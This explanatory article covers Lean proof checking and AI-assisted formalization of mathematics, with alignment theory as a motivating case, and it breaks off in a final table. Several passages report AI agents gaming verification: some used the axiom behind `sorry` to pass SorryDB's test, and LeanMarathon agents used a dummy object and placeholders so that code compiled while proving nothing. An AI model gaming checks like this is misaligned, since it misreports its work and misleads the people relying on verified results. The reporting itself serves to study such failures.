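# Machine-checked proofs and AI-assisted formalization in alignment theory

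## Proofs, heuristic arguments and proof assistants

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs. A person or an AI system writes definitions, a statement and a proof in a formal language, and the program accepts the proof only if every step follows the rules of that language. The best known proof assistant in AI safety work is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft Research in 2013. Alignment theory is the part of AI safety research in which researchers try to work out in advance, by reasoning, how capable AI systems will behave and what would make them do what people want. It contains some theorems but consists mostly of arguments that nobody has proved.

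One claim in alignment theory is that agents with very different goals will mostly seek power, because power helps with nearly any goal. Another is that when two AI systems debate, the honest one can convince a judge who could never have found the answer alone. A third is that two minds that model the same data well should, under the right conditions, end up with concepts that translate into each other.

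Instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with many different goals would tend to seek power, sounds as if it could be a theorem. Omohundro (2008) and Bostrom (2012) argued for it in prose. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) then formulated it mathematically using Markov decision processes. In these models, an agent moves from state to state, its actions determine the odds of where it lands next, and a reward function scores how well it does. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much expected reward as possible. Turner and colleagues proved that certain symmetries in the environment are enough to make optimal policies tend to seek power.

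That theorem can be correct and still do little to confirm or relieve the original worry. The real world is not fully observable, as Turner and Tadepalli pointed out in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, and a trained agent may fall far short of optimal reward. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) separates three versions of instrumental convergence that differ in strength, and suggests that they will predict real behaviour better where agents have a chance at absolute or near-absolute power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that neither the prose arguments nor the theorems establish the strong version on which the case for catastrophe rests. Much of the disagreement is therefore now about which statement to prove.

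### What a heuristic argument is

A proof derives a conclusion from stated assumptions, with each step following from a rule. If the steps are sound, later discoveries can't overturn the conclusion unless someone gives up an assumption. A heuristic argument also supports its conclusion, but further considerations can overturn it even if the assumptions stay the same.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, illustrate the difference between a proof and a heuristic argument with twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A random whole number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. Nobody knows how to calculate the chance that x and x + 2 are both prime, but multiplying the two probabilities as if the events were independent gives about 1/(ln N)². That predicts about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N. This number grows without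 limit as N increases, so there should be infinitely many twin primes.

The same calculation for x and x + 1 also predicts infinitely many pairs of primes, with probability 1. But 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. The calculated probability accounted for bad luck, but not for the possibility that the person calculating had missed something. For twin primes, the known corrections raise the estimate by only about 30%, but without a proof no one can rule out a further fact that would overturn the prediction.

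A heuristic argument can still be a good one. A proof has to rule out every coincidence, including those nobody has thought of, which is usually far harder than making a good guess from the visible structure. Christiano and colleagues think they could find a heuristic argument they'd believe for more than 75% of the unsolved number theory problems listed on Wikipedia, though they warn readers not to take the figure too seriously.

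The prose argument about power arguably has the same structure as the one about primes. For a goal chosen at random, extra resources often help and seldom hurt. Applying this to real AI systems requires assuming that training doesn't favour the exceptions, the goals for which power is useless. That may be true, but it is a hidden assumption, one the argument needs but doesn't state. *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy* makes the general complaint that researchers in agent foundations, the most mathematical branch of alignment theory, sometimes leave their assumptions unstated and work backwards from abstractions.

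Researchers can't simply prove what they need, partly because the definitions aren't ready. *Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025) describes a field that studies real-world agents with almost purely mathematical methods, while its researchers are still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones. Altair also sees little use for experiments, since the powerful agents in question did not exist and the models of the day did not display the phenomenon. A long reply under the essay disputes this, arguing that humans and present-day AI models are both agents to some degree. If a theory of agency explains nothing about either, the reply argues, it is hard to see why anyone should trust it about the next system. The objection is strong, and it applies to theorems as much as to looser arguments, because even a flawless proof can be about the wrong object.

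The other part of the answer is that turning a plausible claim into a proved one takes time, money and attention. Referees at a leading journal spent years reviewing Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, and could not certify all of it. Getting a computer to check it took about 20 work-years and some 500,000 lines of proof script, The Indian Express reports. Few people would put that much effort into an alignment claim whose definitions might change next year. AI systems have now sharply reduced the effort required. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its Claude model had put a known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days.

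### How Lean checks a proof

Every expression in Lean has a type. The number 3 has the type of natural numbers, and a function from numbers to numbers has a type of its own. Statements are types too, and the members of a statement's type are its proofs. To prove a statement p, as Lean's own textbook puts the matter, one has to exhibit a term of type p. Take the statement that "p and q" implies "q and p". A proof of "p and q" is a pair, with a proof of p on the left and a proof of q on the right. A proof of the implication is a function that takes such a pair and returns it with the halves swapped:

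```lean
example (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p :=
  fun h => ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The second line is the proof term. Checking it means working out its type and comparing that with the statement, which is mechanical. The part of Lean that does this, the kernel, is small, with roughly 8,000 lines of code according to *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Freer and Subramanian, 2026). Instead of writing long proof terms by hand, people use tactics, which are small programs that search for a term. Lean's reference manual explains that a faulty tactic does no lasting harm because whatever it produces still has to pass the kernel. A proof from a language model has to pass the same check, so the search that produced it doesn't need to be reliable.

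Proofs in Lean start from its built-in rules and from axioms, which are statements taken as given. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three axioms. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second lets a user group related objects together and treat them as one. Mathlib builds the real numbers this way, by treating sequences of fractions that close in on the same point as one number. The third is the axiom of choice, which picks an element out of anything that isn't empty. Users can add their own axioms, but a false axiom makes it possible to prove any statement, including 1 = 0.

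In Lean, the keyword `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, so an author can state a theorem without proving it. It relies on a special axiom that, in the words of Lean's manual, "can be used to prove anything". According to Lean's page on validating proofs, the editor shows a tick beside a theorem whose own proof is complete, even if a lemma it depends on still uses `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` exposes such gaps by listing every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or indirectly, including the one behind `sorry`.

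Almost everyone who formalizes a proof builds on results that others have already formalized. Mathlib, Lean's shared library, held 266,437 theorems and 127,144 definitions from 772 contributors in March 2026. It still has gaps, and Freer and Subramanian note that formalizing a missing prerequisite can take more work than formalizing the theorem that needs it. Alignment theorists run into this too, because several of their claims use information theory, and *Aligning Information Theory and Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Mathlib has only some basic results in that field.

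Formalizing a result involves three separate tasks: writing the statement in formal language, finding a proof, and checking the proof. The twin prime conjecture can be stated in one line of Lean, `∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p > n, p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime`, but nobody has found a proof. Hales had found a proof of Kepler's conjecture, but it was hard to check. In alignment theory the difficulty often starts with the statement, since Mathlib has no agreed definition of an agent, or of an agent that seeks power. Lean's kernel only checks the proof. *AIProver* (2026), which describes an AI system that translates mathematics into Lean, leaves a judge to decide whether the formal theorem matches the original.

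### Does every agent have a best action?

Alignment arguments are full of sentences like "the agent picks its best action". Suppose an author decides to write down the premise behind them. There is a set A of actions and a utility function u that gives each action a real number. The claim is that some action a is at least as good as every action b:

```lean
theorem best_action (A : Type) (u : A → ℝ) :
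    ∃ a : A, ∀ b : A, u b ≤ u a := by
  sorry
```

Lean accepts this with only a warning about the `sorry`, because the statement is well formed and every symbol has a meaning, but the statement is false. Suppose the actions are the natural numbers and u(n) = n, so that the agent names a number and receives that many dollars. Whatever number it names, the next one pays more. The claim also fails when A is empty, because then there is no action to choose, a case few people think of when writing in English.

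So the sentence had two hidden assumptions. With both of them stated, it becomes a special case of a theorem that the Lean community's *Lemmas relating fintypes and order/lattice structure*, a page of Mathlib's documentation, lists as `Finite.exists_max`:

```lean
theorem best_action (A : Type) [Finite A] [Nonempty A]
    (u : A → ℝ) : ∃ a : A, ∀ b : A, u b ≤ u a :=
  Finite.exists_max u
```

The author would have learned some of this from Lean. If they had tried to apply the library theorem to the first version, Lean would have stopped with the kind of error described on its error page *About: synthInstanceFailed*, because nothing established that A is finite. Once they supplied that, a second error would have shown that they also needed to establish that A is nonempty. In this way, a proof assistant does expose hidden assumptions.

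But the error means only that this particular theorem needs A to be finite. It doesn't mean that the claim is false without it, and an author who had tried some other route would just have got stuck, with no way to tell a false statement from a hard one. To know that the first version is false, somebody has to think of the counterexample and prove that it works:

```lean
example : ¬ ∃ a : ℕ, ∀ b : ℕ, b ≤ a :=
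  fun ⟨a, h⟩ => Nat.not_succ_le_self a (h (a + 1))
```

The term takes a supposed largest number a and a proof h that nothing exceeds it. It applies h to a + 1 and passes the result, that a + 1 does not exceed a, to a library lemma that refutes it. An author who never looked for this refutation and kept building on the version with `sorry` could combine the two and prove anything. The kernel would accept every step, and only the list of axioms would reveal the use of `sorry`.

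The author would not have learned from Lean either that finiteness is a stronger condition than necessary. The natural numbers are infinite, but with u(n) = −n they have a best element, 0. An agent that can toss a biased coin between two actions has infinitely many options, one for each bias, and one of them is always best, but the repaired theorem doesn't cover this case. Mathlib's version also requires that any two values of the function can be compared. The real numbers meet this third condition automatically, so the author never had to ask whether a real agent can rank every pair of its options.

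Worst of all, the author might have swapped the two quantifiers and written `∀ b : A, ∃ a : A, u b ≤ u a`. This means only that for every action there is one at least as good, which is true because each action is as good as itself. Lean would accept a one-line proof of it whether `A` was the natural numbers or the empty set, and the author would have a machine-checked but trivial theorem named `best_action`.

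Formalization has caught less trivial errors in real projects. Freer and Subramanian report that a Lean model of Amazon's authorization language Cedar exposed four bugs that testing had missed. During the formalization of a theorem on sphere packing in eight dimensions, an AI-assisted contribution found a factor missing from the written plan. Alignment theory has looser definitions than either project, and far fewer people have checked it. What have people found so far when they checked alignment claims with a proof assistant? If a proof that once took years now takes days, should the field still rely on heuristic arguments as much as it does?

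## How AI systems write machine-checked proofs, and what a proof now costs

An AI system formalizes a long argument in much the same way a person would. It plans the proof in ordinary language, splits the plan into lemmas, writes the lemmas in Lean, reads the checker's error messages, fixes what failed and combines the lemmas into a full proof. A small example includes all of these steps.

Take again an agent that can leave its choice to chance, as with the biased coin. Can it do better that way than by taking its best action? With finitely many actions it can't, at least on average. The informal proof is short. If the best action has utility m, then every action has utility at most m, and an average of numbers that are at most m is itself at most m. The last step can be a lemma of its own:

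```lean
lemma average_le (A : Type) [Fintype A] (u p : A → ℝ) (m : ℝ)
    (hu : ∀ b, u b ≤ m) (hsum : ∑ b, p b = 1) :
    ∑ b, p b * u b ≤ m := by
  sorry
```

Here `p b` is the probability that the agent takes action `b`, `∑` sums over all actions, and `hu` and `hsum` name the two assumptions. To fill the `sorry`, a system might compare the sums term by term, reasoning that `p b * u b` should be at most `p b * m` because `u b` is at most `m`. Lean rejects this attempt with an "unsolved goals" error and prints the remaining goal, `0 ≤ p b`. This goal remains because multiplying by a negative number would reverse the inequality, and nothing in the lemma rules out negative probabilities.

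The lemma is in fact false as it stands. Weights of 2 and −1 add up to 1, and with utilities of 0 and −1 they give an "average" of 1, which is higher than either. The repair is to add the missing assumption, which the main theorem then needs too:

```lean
lemma average_le (A : Type) [Fintype A] (u p : A → ℝ) (m : ℝ)
    (hu : ∀ b, u b ≤ m) (hp : ∀ b, 0 ≤ p b) (hsum : ∑ b, p b = 1) :
    ∑ b, p b * u b ≤ m :=
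  calc ∑ b, p b * u b
      ≤ ∑ b, p b * m := Finset.sum_le_sum fun b _ =>
          mul_le_mul_of_nonneg_left (hu b) (hp b)
    _ = m := by rw [← Finset.sum_mul, hsum, one_mul]

theorem no_gain_from_chance (A : Type) [Fintype A] [Nonempty A]
    (u p : A → ℝ) (hp : ∀ b, 0 ≤ p b) (hsum : ∑ b, p b = 1) :
    ∃ a, ∑ b, p b * u b ≤ u a :=
  let ⟨a, ha⟩ := Finite.exists_max u
  ⟨a, average_le A u p (u a) ha hp hsum⟩
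```

The last two lines are the assembly. They get the best action from the library theorem `Finite.exists_max` and apply the lemma to it.

A research paper takes many things for granted, such as that probabilities aren't negative, and a single agent that tries to deal with all of them tends to lose track. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the work among four kinds of agent. One reads the paper and writes a blueprint, a Lean file that states every lemma with `sorry` in place of its proof and keeps the ordinary-language version beside it. Another compares the main theorems in the blueprint with statements that researchers supplied. Workers then take one lemma each, starting with those that don't depend on anything unproved. Before trying to prove its lemma, a worker looks for a simple counterexample, such as an extreme value that breaks the claim. One estimate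 turned out to imply that 1 ≤ 0. When a worker reports a defect like this, a repair agent fixes the affected part of the blueprint.

Workers can't edit the formal statement they are trying to prove, so they can't make their task easier by weakening it. A proof enters the shared file only after an automatic check confirms that it compiles.

In larger projects, whenever an agent changes a file, Lean has to recompile everything that depends on it, and agents that edit the same files interfere with each other's work. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that avoids much of this by storing each theorem's statement separately from its proof. An agent can then prove a theorem from unproved lemmas while other agents work on those lemmas. An agent can also submit a proof of a statement's negation, which shows that the statement is false and not just hard to prove.

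### Why a checker gives a usable training reward

Lean's proof checks can also help train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. Scoring proofs in ordinary language is slow work for experts, because a wrong proof can read just as well as a right one. Zhang and colleagues note that of 200 AI-written solutions Google DeepMind reported on in a survey of Erdős problems, questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, only 6.5% were "meaningfully correct". Lean's kernel checks a formal proof automatically, and the result doesn't depend on how fluent the writing is. Unless Lean itself has a bug, like the one behind Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), a proof that passes is a proof of the formal statement.

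Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof in 2024, when it reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and published the method in *Nature* in 2025. Training it required far more formal problems than people had written. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes how a language model translated about a million problems, from middle-school exercises to olympiad questions, into about 80 million Lean statements, which AlphaProof then trained on.

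Some of the translations were presumably wrong, but this does little harm in training, because the kernel can still check whether a proof of a mistranslated problem is correct. Mistranslation matters much more when somebody wants one particular claim proved.

With a yes-or-no score, a model has nothing to learn from a hard problem if every attempt fails, because every attempt gets the same score. For such problems, AlphaProof generated variants and kept training on them together with the original, so that success on one could help with the others.

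Later systems did better in competitions. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists Seed-Prover 1.5, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent. In the 2025 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems, and the other two systems each solved all 12. Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 olympiad.

General-purpose models learned to do the same work. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports the surprising result that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps by itself, although it still needed a person as project manager. One likely reason is that Lean is also a programming language, so a coding agent can work on a proof as it does on other code, by editing files, running a compiler, reading the errors and trying again. By September 2026, the theoretical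 computer science blog Computational Complexity (2026) was comparing Lean with Python, on the grounds that people no longer need to write code in either because AI can generate it.

### Filling gaps in unfinished projects

Competition problems are self-contained, but a lemma in the middle of a real project depends on definitions recently written for that project. To test AI systems on this kind of work, Letson, Sarra and colleagues (2026), in *SorryDB*, collected the `sorry`s that people had left in 78 Lean projects on GitHub. Their January 2026 collection holds 5,663, and they tested on 1,000 recent ones from across the projects. Of these, 562 came from efforts to formalize particular theorems, and most of the rest came from teaching materials, libraries and tools.

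The task is to replace one `sorry` with a proof. A program then checks that the file compiles, that it has exactly one fewer gap, and that the remaining gaps are unchanged. The table gives the share of the 1,000 gaps that each approach filled.

| Approach | One attempt | 32 separate attempts | Up to 16 attempts with error messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's own automatic tactics | 8.4% | – | – |
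| Kimina Prover 8B, trained for proofs | 1.8% | 7.7% | – |
| GPT 5.2 | 6.2% | 13.2% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.8% | 15.4% | 27.1% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 10.8% | 20.5% | 27.9% |
| Gemini Flash 3 with library search | – | – | 30.3% |

Error messages made the biggest difference. Claude Opus 4.5 filled nearly twice as many gaps with 16 attempts and the compiler's error messages as with 32 attempts without them. Kimina Prover, a model trained specifically to write proofs, did badly even with 32 attempts. Letson and colleagues suggest that such models were trained mainly on competition problems and older versions of Lean. The approaches also succeeded on different gaps, and together filled 35.7%.

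Searching the library helped overall but was sometimes a hindrance. One gap, in a project on Brownian motion, required a proof that a function keeps a certain kind of continuity when its size is squared. Gemini with a search tool kept looking for a lemma that did not exist. Without the tool, the same model built the proof from the two parts of the project's definition of that continuity.

The best score, 30.3%, probably understates what systems can do now, because the models date from about the end of 2025 and the field has advanced a good deal since. Some of the gaps may also be false statements, which can't be proved. The rules forbid adding a separate lemma or importing another part of the library, which excludes one of the main steps in the loop. The best run cost only about $967 for all 1,000 gaps, or a little over $3 for each one filled.

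Some agents also got around the test by using the axiom behind `sorry` directly, without the keyword. Letson and colleagues had to write a script to remove such answers.

### Formalizing whole papers

LeanMarathon, the system with four kinds of agent, covers what SorryDB leaves out. Zhang and colleagues gave it two 2026 papers on Erdős problems whose results AI had helped find. All the agents ran on GPT-5.5 without web access. In three runs, the system proved all seven target theorems and the lemmas they needed, 258 statements in total. The runs cost $189, $257 and $624 at GPT-5.5's public prices, or about $4 per proved statement. The two cheaper runs each took under 12 hours, not counting time waiting for automatic checks, and the third took 41 hours.

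Aristotle, the only commercial Lean agent that Zhang and colleagues could access, failed on both papers. It worked for 40 hours on the first and left the two hardest steps as `sorry`. On the second, it produced a 24-line file whose only theorem had no proof.

The first paper's proof has a gap. It relies on the terms of a sequence growing exponentially over a whole stretch, up to and just beyond a chosen position R, but the choice of R guarantees this only for the term after R, and the term at R may be too small. A worker flagged the step, and the repair agent reached the same conclusion using a weaker lemma, so the theorem still holds. Most of the problems in these runs came from LeanMarathon itself, though. In the largest run, the repair agents traced 26 of 32 defects to a blueprint that had departed from the paper, and only 6 to omissions or errors in the paper.

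How the agents are organized matters a great deal. An earlier version of LeanMarathon worked on the same first paper for about 12 days without proving any of the four main theorems. Its repair agents had no access to the paper, so when a lemma failed they introduced new machinery that the original proof never used. Its workers were allowed to give up on any lemma whose proof they estimated would exceed a set length, and they often did. After Zhang and colleagues changed both rules and started again, the system finished in about three days.

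LeanMarathon failed to formalize OpenAI's disproof of a conjecture by Erdős about distances between points in the plane. The disproof relies on deep number theory, almost none of which is in Mathlib, and LeanMarathon does not let its agents assume missing results as axioms. The agents instead defined a dummy object, treated it as the number system the proof needed, and filled in a key step with placeholder values. The resulting code compiled but proved nothing of interest, and the run stalled when later steps needed the actual number system.

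### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem faced the same shortage of formalized mathematics on a far larger scale. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof is 129 pages long and draws on decades of earlier work, most of which nobody had formalized. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had £1 million to formalize a proof over five years, but he explains on his blog in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that he had promised only to reduce the theorem to results known by the 1980s.

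Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the first attempts to have Claude formalize the theorem failed. The agents made some progress, but then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Moving the work to Prove2Me helped, because a graph of theorem statements there showed the agents what remained to be done. Dozens of agents then finished the proof in 11 days in August 2026. It has about 13 million lines of Lean and some 29,500 theorems, and is more than five times the size of Mathlib. A good part of the proof is number theory that Mathlib lacked.

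People gave the agents little guidance. The researcher in charge sent occasional messages such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". A companion paper, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, says that people wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. The agents were also poor at predicting how long their work would take. On the fifth morning, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of the proof of an important theorem by Barry Mazur, but they finished it that evening.

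The timeline also shows that the agents' informal reasoning was far from reliable. About an hour and a half before the end, one agent objected to a lemma that another had approved. The lemma treated two maps as equal because they agreed after multiplication by a number r, but two such maps can differ by a point that multiplication by r sends to zero. The agent that had approved the lemma rechecked its argument and found two mistakes. Agents routinely checked each other's statements before anyone tried to prove them, which caught several false ones early. A false lemma that got through would have wasted effort, but Lean would not have accepted a proof of it.

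Afterwards, Anthropic's team rebuilt the whole proof from its source files and confirmed that it uses only Lean's three standard axioms. A separate program that reimplements Lean's kernel also accepted the proof. Buzzard compiled the code, and it passed his own check.

The comparison of 11 days with five years is striking but uneven. Claude's proof follows the 1990s argument and proves the deep results behind it only in the special cases it needs. It also contains 106 files that the agents adapted from Buzzard's project and an earlier one. Buzzard still has work to do on formalizing a more modern proof, adding general definitions to Mathlib, and preparing a guide that lets people explore the argument. He writes that we learn "essentially nothing" mathematically from the new result, because he was already 99.9% sure that the theorem's proof was right, but he was impressed by the evidence of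 what AI systems can now formalize.

### Which costs fell

Of everything a machine-checked proof requires, skilled human time has fallen the most. Floris van Doorn, who helped produce a Lean proof of Carleson's theorem in analysis, estimated that formalizing one textbook page takes days to weeks. The Liquid Tensor Experiment, which formalized a difficult result by the Fields medallist Peter Scholze, took volunteers about 18 months. By contrast, Chen and colleagues cite a swarm of AI agents that formalized a 500-page graduate textbook in about a week.

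Formal proofs used to take so much work partly because they are long. The ratio of a formal proof's length to that of its informal original is called the de Bruijn factor, after Nicolaas de Bruijn, who developed an early computer system for checking proofs. AI systems have not lowered this ratio and may well have raised it. For one theorem in the LeanMarathon runs, 62 lines of proof in the paper became about 84 separate pieces in Lean. A step the paper calls "a routine calculation" became about 14 lemmas, and one it covers with "an induction gives" became 22 pieces. If the 84 pieces are of average length for their file, the 62 lines became about 6,000, a ratio of nearly 100, although the 6,000 include the ordinary-language text in the file. For Fermat's Last Theorem, the ratio depends on how much of the earlier literature counts as part of the proof. Even spread over 5,000 pages, 13 million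 lines of Lean would come to 2,600 per page. Typing all this would have taken a person a lifetime, but length matters much less for a machine that writes around the clock.

It is harder to say how much money the Fermat proof saved, because Anthropic gives no figure in dollars. It says the run used about six billion output tokens, the units in which language models produce text, from an internal research model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. At the $30 per million output tokens that Zhang and colleagues paid for GPT-5.5, those tokens would cost $180,000. The full price would be higher, since providers also charge for the text a model reads. The prices and totals that Zhang and colleagues give imply that reading made up more than half the cost of their run on the first paper. If the Fermat agents read in the same proportion, the bill would pass $400,000. This is a rough guess based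 on another company's prices, and it leaves out the failed attempts, the staff and the machines that ran Lean. Buzzard wonders whether Anthropic spent more than his £1 million, and the published figures don't rule that out.

Few proofs are close to that size. Anthropic describes a smaller experiment in which agents running on three personal Claude Max subscriptions took three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes. An alignment theorem a few pages long is much closer in scale to this, or to the LeanMarathon runs at a few hundred dollars each, than to the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

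### Which costs appeared

The length of machine-written proofs makes them harder to compile, maintain and read. Buzzard found that the Fermat proof takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib on a machine with 96 processor cores. A full build takes 5 hours and 52 minutes, according to Claude's assessment of the proof in Anthropic's companion paper.

According to the same assessment, agents often proved the same thing more than once because they worked on each theorem in isolation. About a fifth of the lines in the proof files are exact copies of material elsewhere in the project, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Updating Lean from version 4.30 to 4.33, and Mathlib to match, required individual repairs to 5,672 of the 29,511 proof files. A human-written library would need repairs too, but its authors would know where to look. The Fermat proof was released without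 comments because Anthropic's team removed the agents' notes, which mixed mathematics with bookkeeping.

An unreadable formal proof is tolerable when people already understand the theorem, because they can read the earlier proof. If an AI system both finds and formalizes a new result, its formal proof may be the only complete version, and it may not help anyone understand why the result is true. Mathlib's maintainers require contributors who use AI to understand everything it wrote for them, and by mid-2026 the library already had more than 2,600 proposed changes waiting. Anthropic does not think a formal proof should replace an explanation written for people.

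A person also has to check that the formal statements mean what they should. On Prove2Me, whoever starts a project must confirm the main theorem, the definitions it relies on and the key lemmas, one by one, before the agents begin. Another agent helps by translating each Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics.

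## Checking that the proved statement is the intended one

When Lean accepts a proof, three things can still be wrong. The formal statement may not mean what its author intended, the proof may depend on an axiom that readers wouldn't accept, and Lean itself may have a bug. The Lean community had to rule out all three in November 2026, when a mathematician claimed to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis.

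The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function, the inputs at which its value is 0. It implies that the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof he had found with Claude. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean but published no version for people to read. According to Hindustan Times, a machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge warned that his account of the parts Claude had worked out "might make zero sense".

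Human referees could do little with this, but Lean could check it. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in a joint statement that "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct" (quoted in Mint, 2026). The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the joint statement.

Kevin Buzzard published four questions to ask about claims of this kind eight days before Alpöge's announcement. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* lists them: whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean.

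### Finding the right statement

A theorem's name is no evidence of what the theorem states. The Lean community's guide *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can define a complicated statement and call it `TheRiemannHypothesis`, even if it has nothing to do with the Riemann hypothesis. Someone can even redefine the natural numbers so that a different claim looks just like Fermat's Last Theorem.

Most wrong statements are probably honest mistakes. Yanahama and Sannai (2026), in *Lean Atlas*, give the example of an AI system that formalizes "3/2 = 1.5" without specifying the kind of number. The system can then produce a valid proof that 3/2 = 1, because division of natural numbers in Lean drops the remainder. They also cite an analysis of 150 failed translations, in which the most common fault was a definition that did not match the original.

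Alpöge avoided this risk by using a statement he had not written. Mathlib already had one, from a project that Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if zeta is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. The zeros at the negative even integers are well understood, and Riemann's claim was not about them. Zeta is undefined at 1, but a function in Lean has to return a value for every input, so Mathlib's version returns a number there that plays no part in the original problem. Excluding 1 keeps that number from affecting the statement.

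A mathematician can check that line in a minute, but its meaning depends on `riemannZeta`, which is built from many further definitions. One can test a definition by proving sanity-check lemmas, which are facts that should follow if the definition is right. For example, Mathlib contains a proof that `riemannZeta s` equals the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … whenever the real part of s is greater than 1, which is how textbooks introduce zeta.

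Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, applied the same idea to the whole hypothesis. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that he checked whether Alpöge's theorem could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis. This is a good way to test whether the theorem's statement is too weak, since a weaker statement would probably not imply them. Some of the equivalents involve only whole numbers and ordinary sums, so they are also much easier to read than the definition of zeta.

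### Proving exactly that statement

Reviewers who have settled on a statement still need to know that a submission proves it, and with 17 million lines they can't find out by reading. Comparator, a Lean tool, does this by comparing two files. Someone the reviewers trust writes the first, called the challenge file, which states the theorem and leaves out the proof:

```lean
theorem target : RiemannHypothesis := by
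  sorry
```

The submitted solution must contain a theorem with the same name. According to Lean's documentation for Comparator, the user also lists the theorems to compare and the axioms to permit. Comparator then checks that the statement and every definition it uses are the same in both files, that the proof uses only the permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts the proof. Comparator would reject the trivial version of `best_action`, which has its two quantifiers swapped, if the challenge file contained the correct version, even though the names match.

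The challenge file can itself be wrong. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion on the Lean community's forum, Rute (2025) argues that such files are worth writing even without Comparator, because they specify the statement to be proved. At the time, he thought Comparator was in beta at best, and he wanted people to stress-test it before anyone needed it.

Less than a year later, Xataka reports, Comparator confirmed that Alpöge had proved Mathlib's statement of the Riemann Hypothesis. Sutherland ran a second comparison with con-leche, an independent checker, on five target statements, which were the hypothesis itself and several extensions of it. People call these extensions the "generalized" Riemann Hypothesis, but that name also covers statements he didn't check. As Menow's *Claude face à Riemann* points out, the extensions he checked cover only Dirichlet L-functions,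 which are relatives of the zeta function.

### Axioms and bugs

For a Lean proof, the command `#print axioms` should list at most the three standard axioms. The joke proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Trail of Bits published fails this test because the command lists a fourth, which means that the proof relies on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. The command would also have exposed some of the proofs in DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its Prover V2 model. In the discussion that Rute started, Niels Voss recounts how those proofs relied on a bug that sometimes filled a gap with `sorry` without warning.

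An author may legitimately add an axiom, for example by openly assuming an established theorem that the proof needs but that would take years to formalize. Rute accepts this in principle, but thinks every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. A reader has to check that each one is stated correctly, as they would for the main theorem, and also that it is true. Alpöge's five main theorems use only the three standard axioms.

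The axiom report can also miss a faulty proof, as it did in 2023 when Jannis Limperg produced a proof of a false statement. Lean files can run programs while Lean builds them, and Lean's manual warns that a malicious library could take over the computer, after which no check run on that computer could be trusted. The people who verified Alpöge's proof therefore ran their checkers on an export, a data file that contains the statements and proofs but can't run programs.

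The kernel can have bugs too, so programmers have written several independently, in different languages. Slides from Lean (2026) list the official one in C++, nanoda and nanobruijn in Rust, and lean4lean in Lean, along with a public site where anyone can submit another. If one kernel accepts a proof and another rejects it, at least one of them has a bug. Writing a second kernel can expose bugs even before anyone runs it. In 2025, Mario Carneiro found a bug in the official kernel while developing lean4lean. In July 2026, Lean released version 4.32.2 to fix another kernel bug, which could have let a false theorem pass even Comparator.

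Independent kernels can have bugs too, so the best protection would be a kernel with a proof of correctness. *Lean4Lean* (2024) gives this as a reason to write a kernel in Lean, because people can then use Lean to prove it correct. According to Mint, con-leche and another checker, con-ron, now come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* says nanoda has such a proof too, but Mint's account of the joint statement names only con-leche and con-ron. Even with such a proof, people still have to trust that Lean's logic is consistent, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that the logic can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent.

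For the Riemann Hypothesis, the checks went as follows:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
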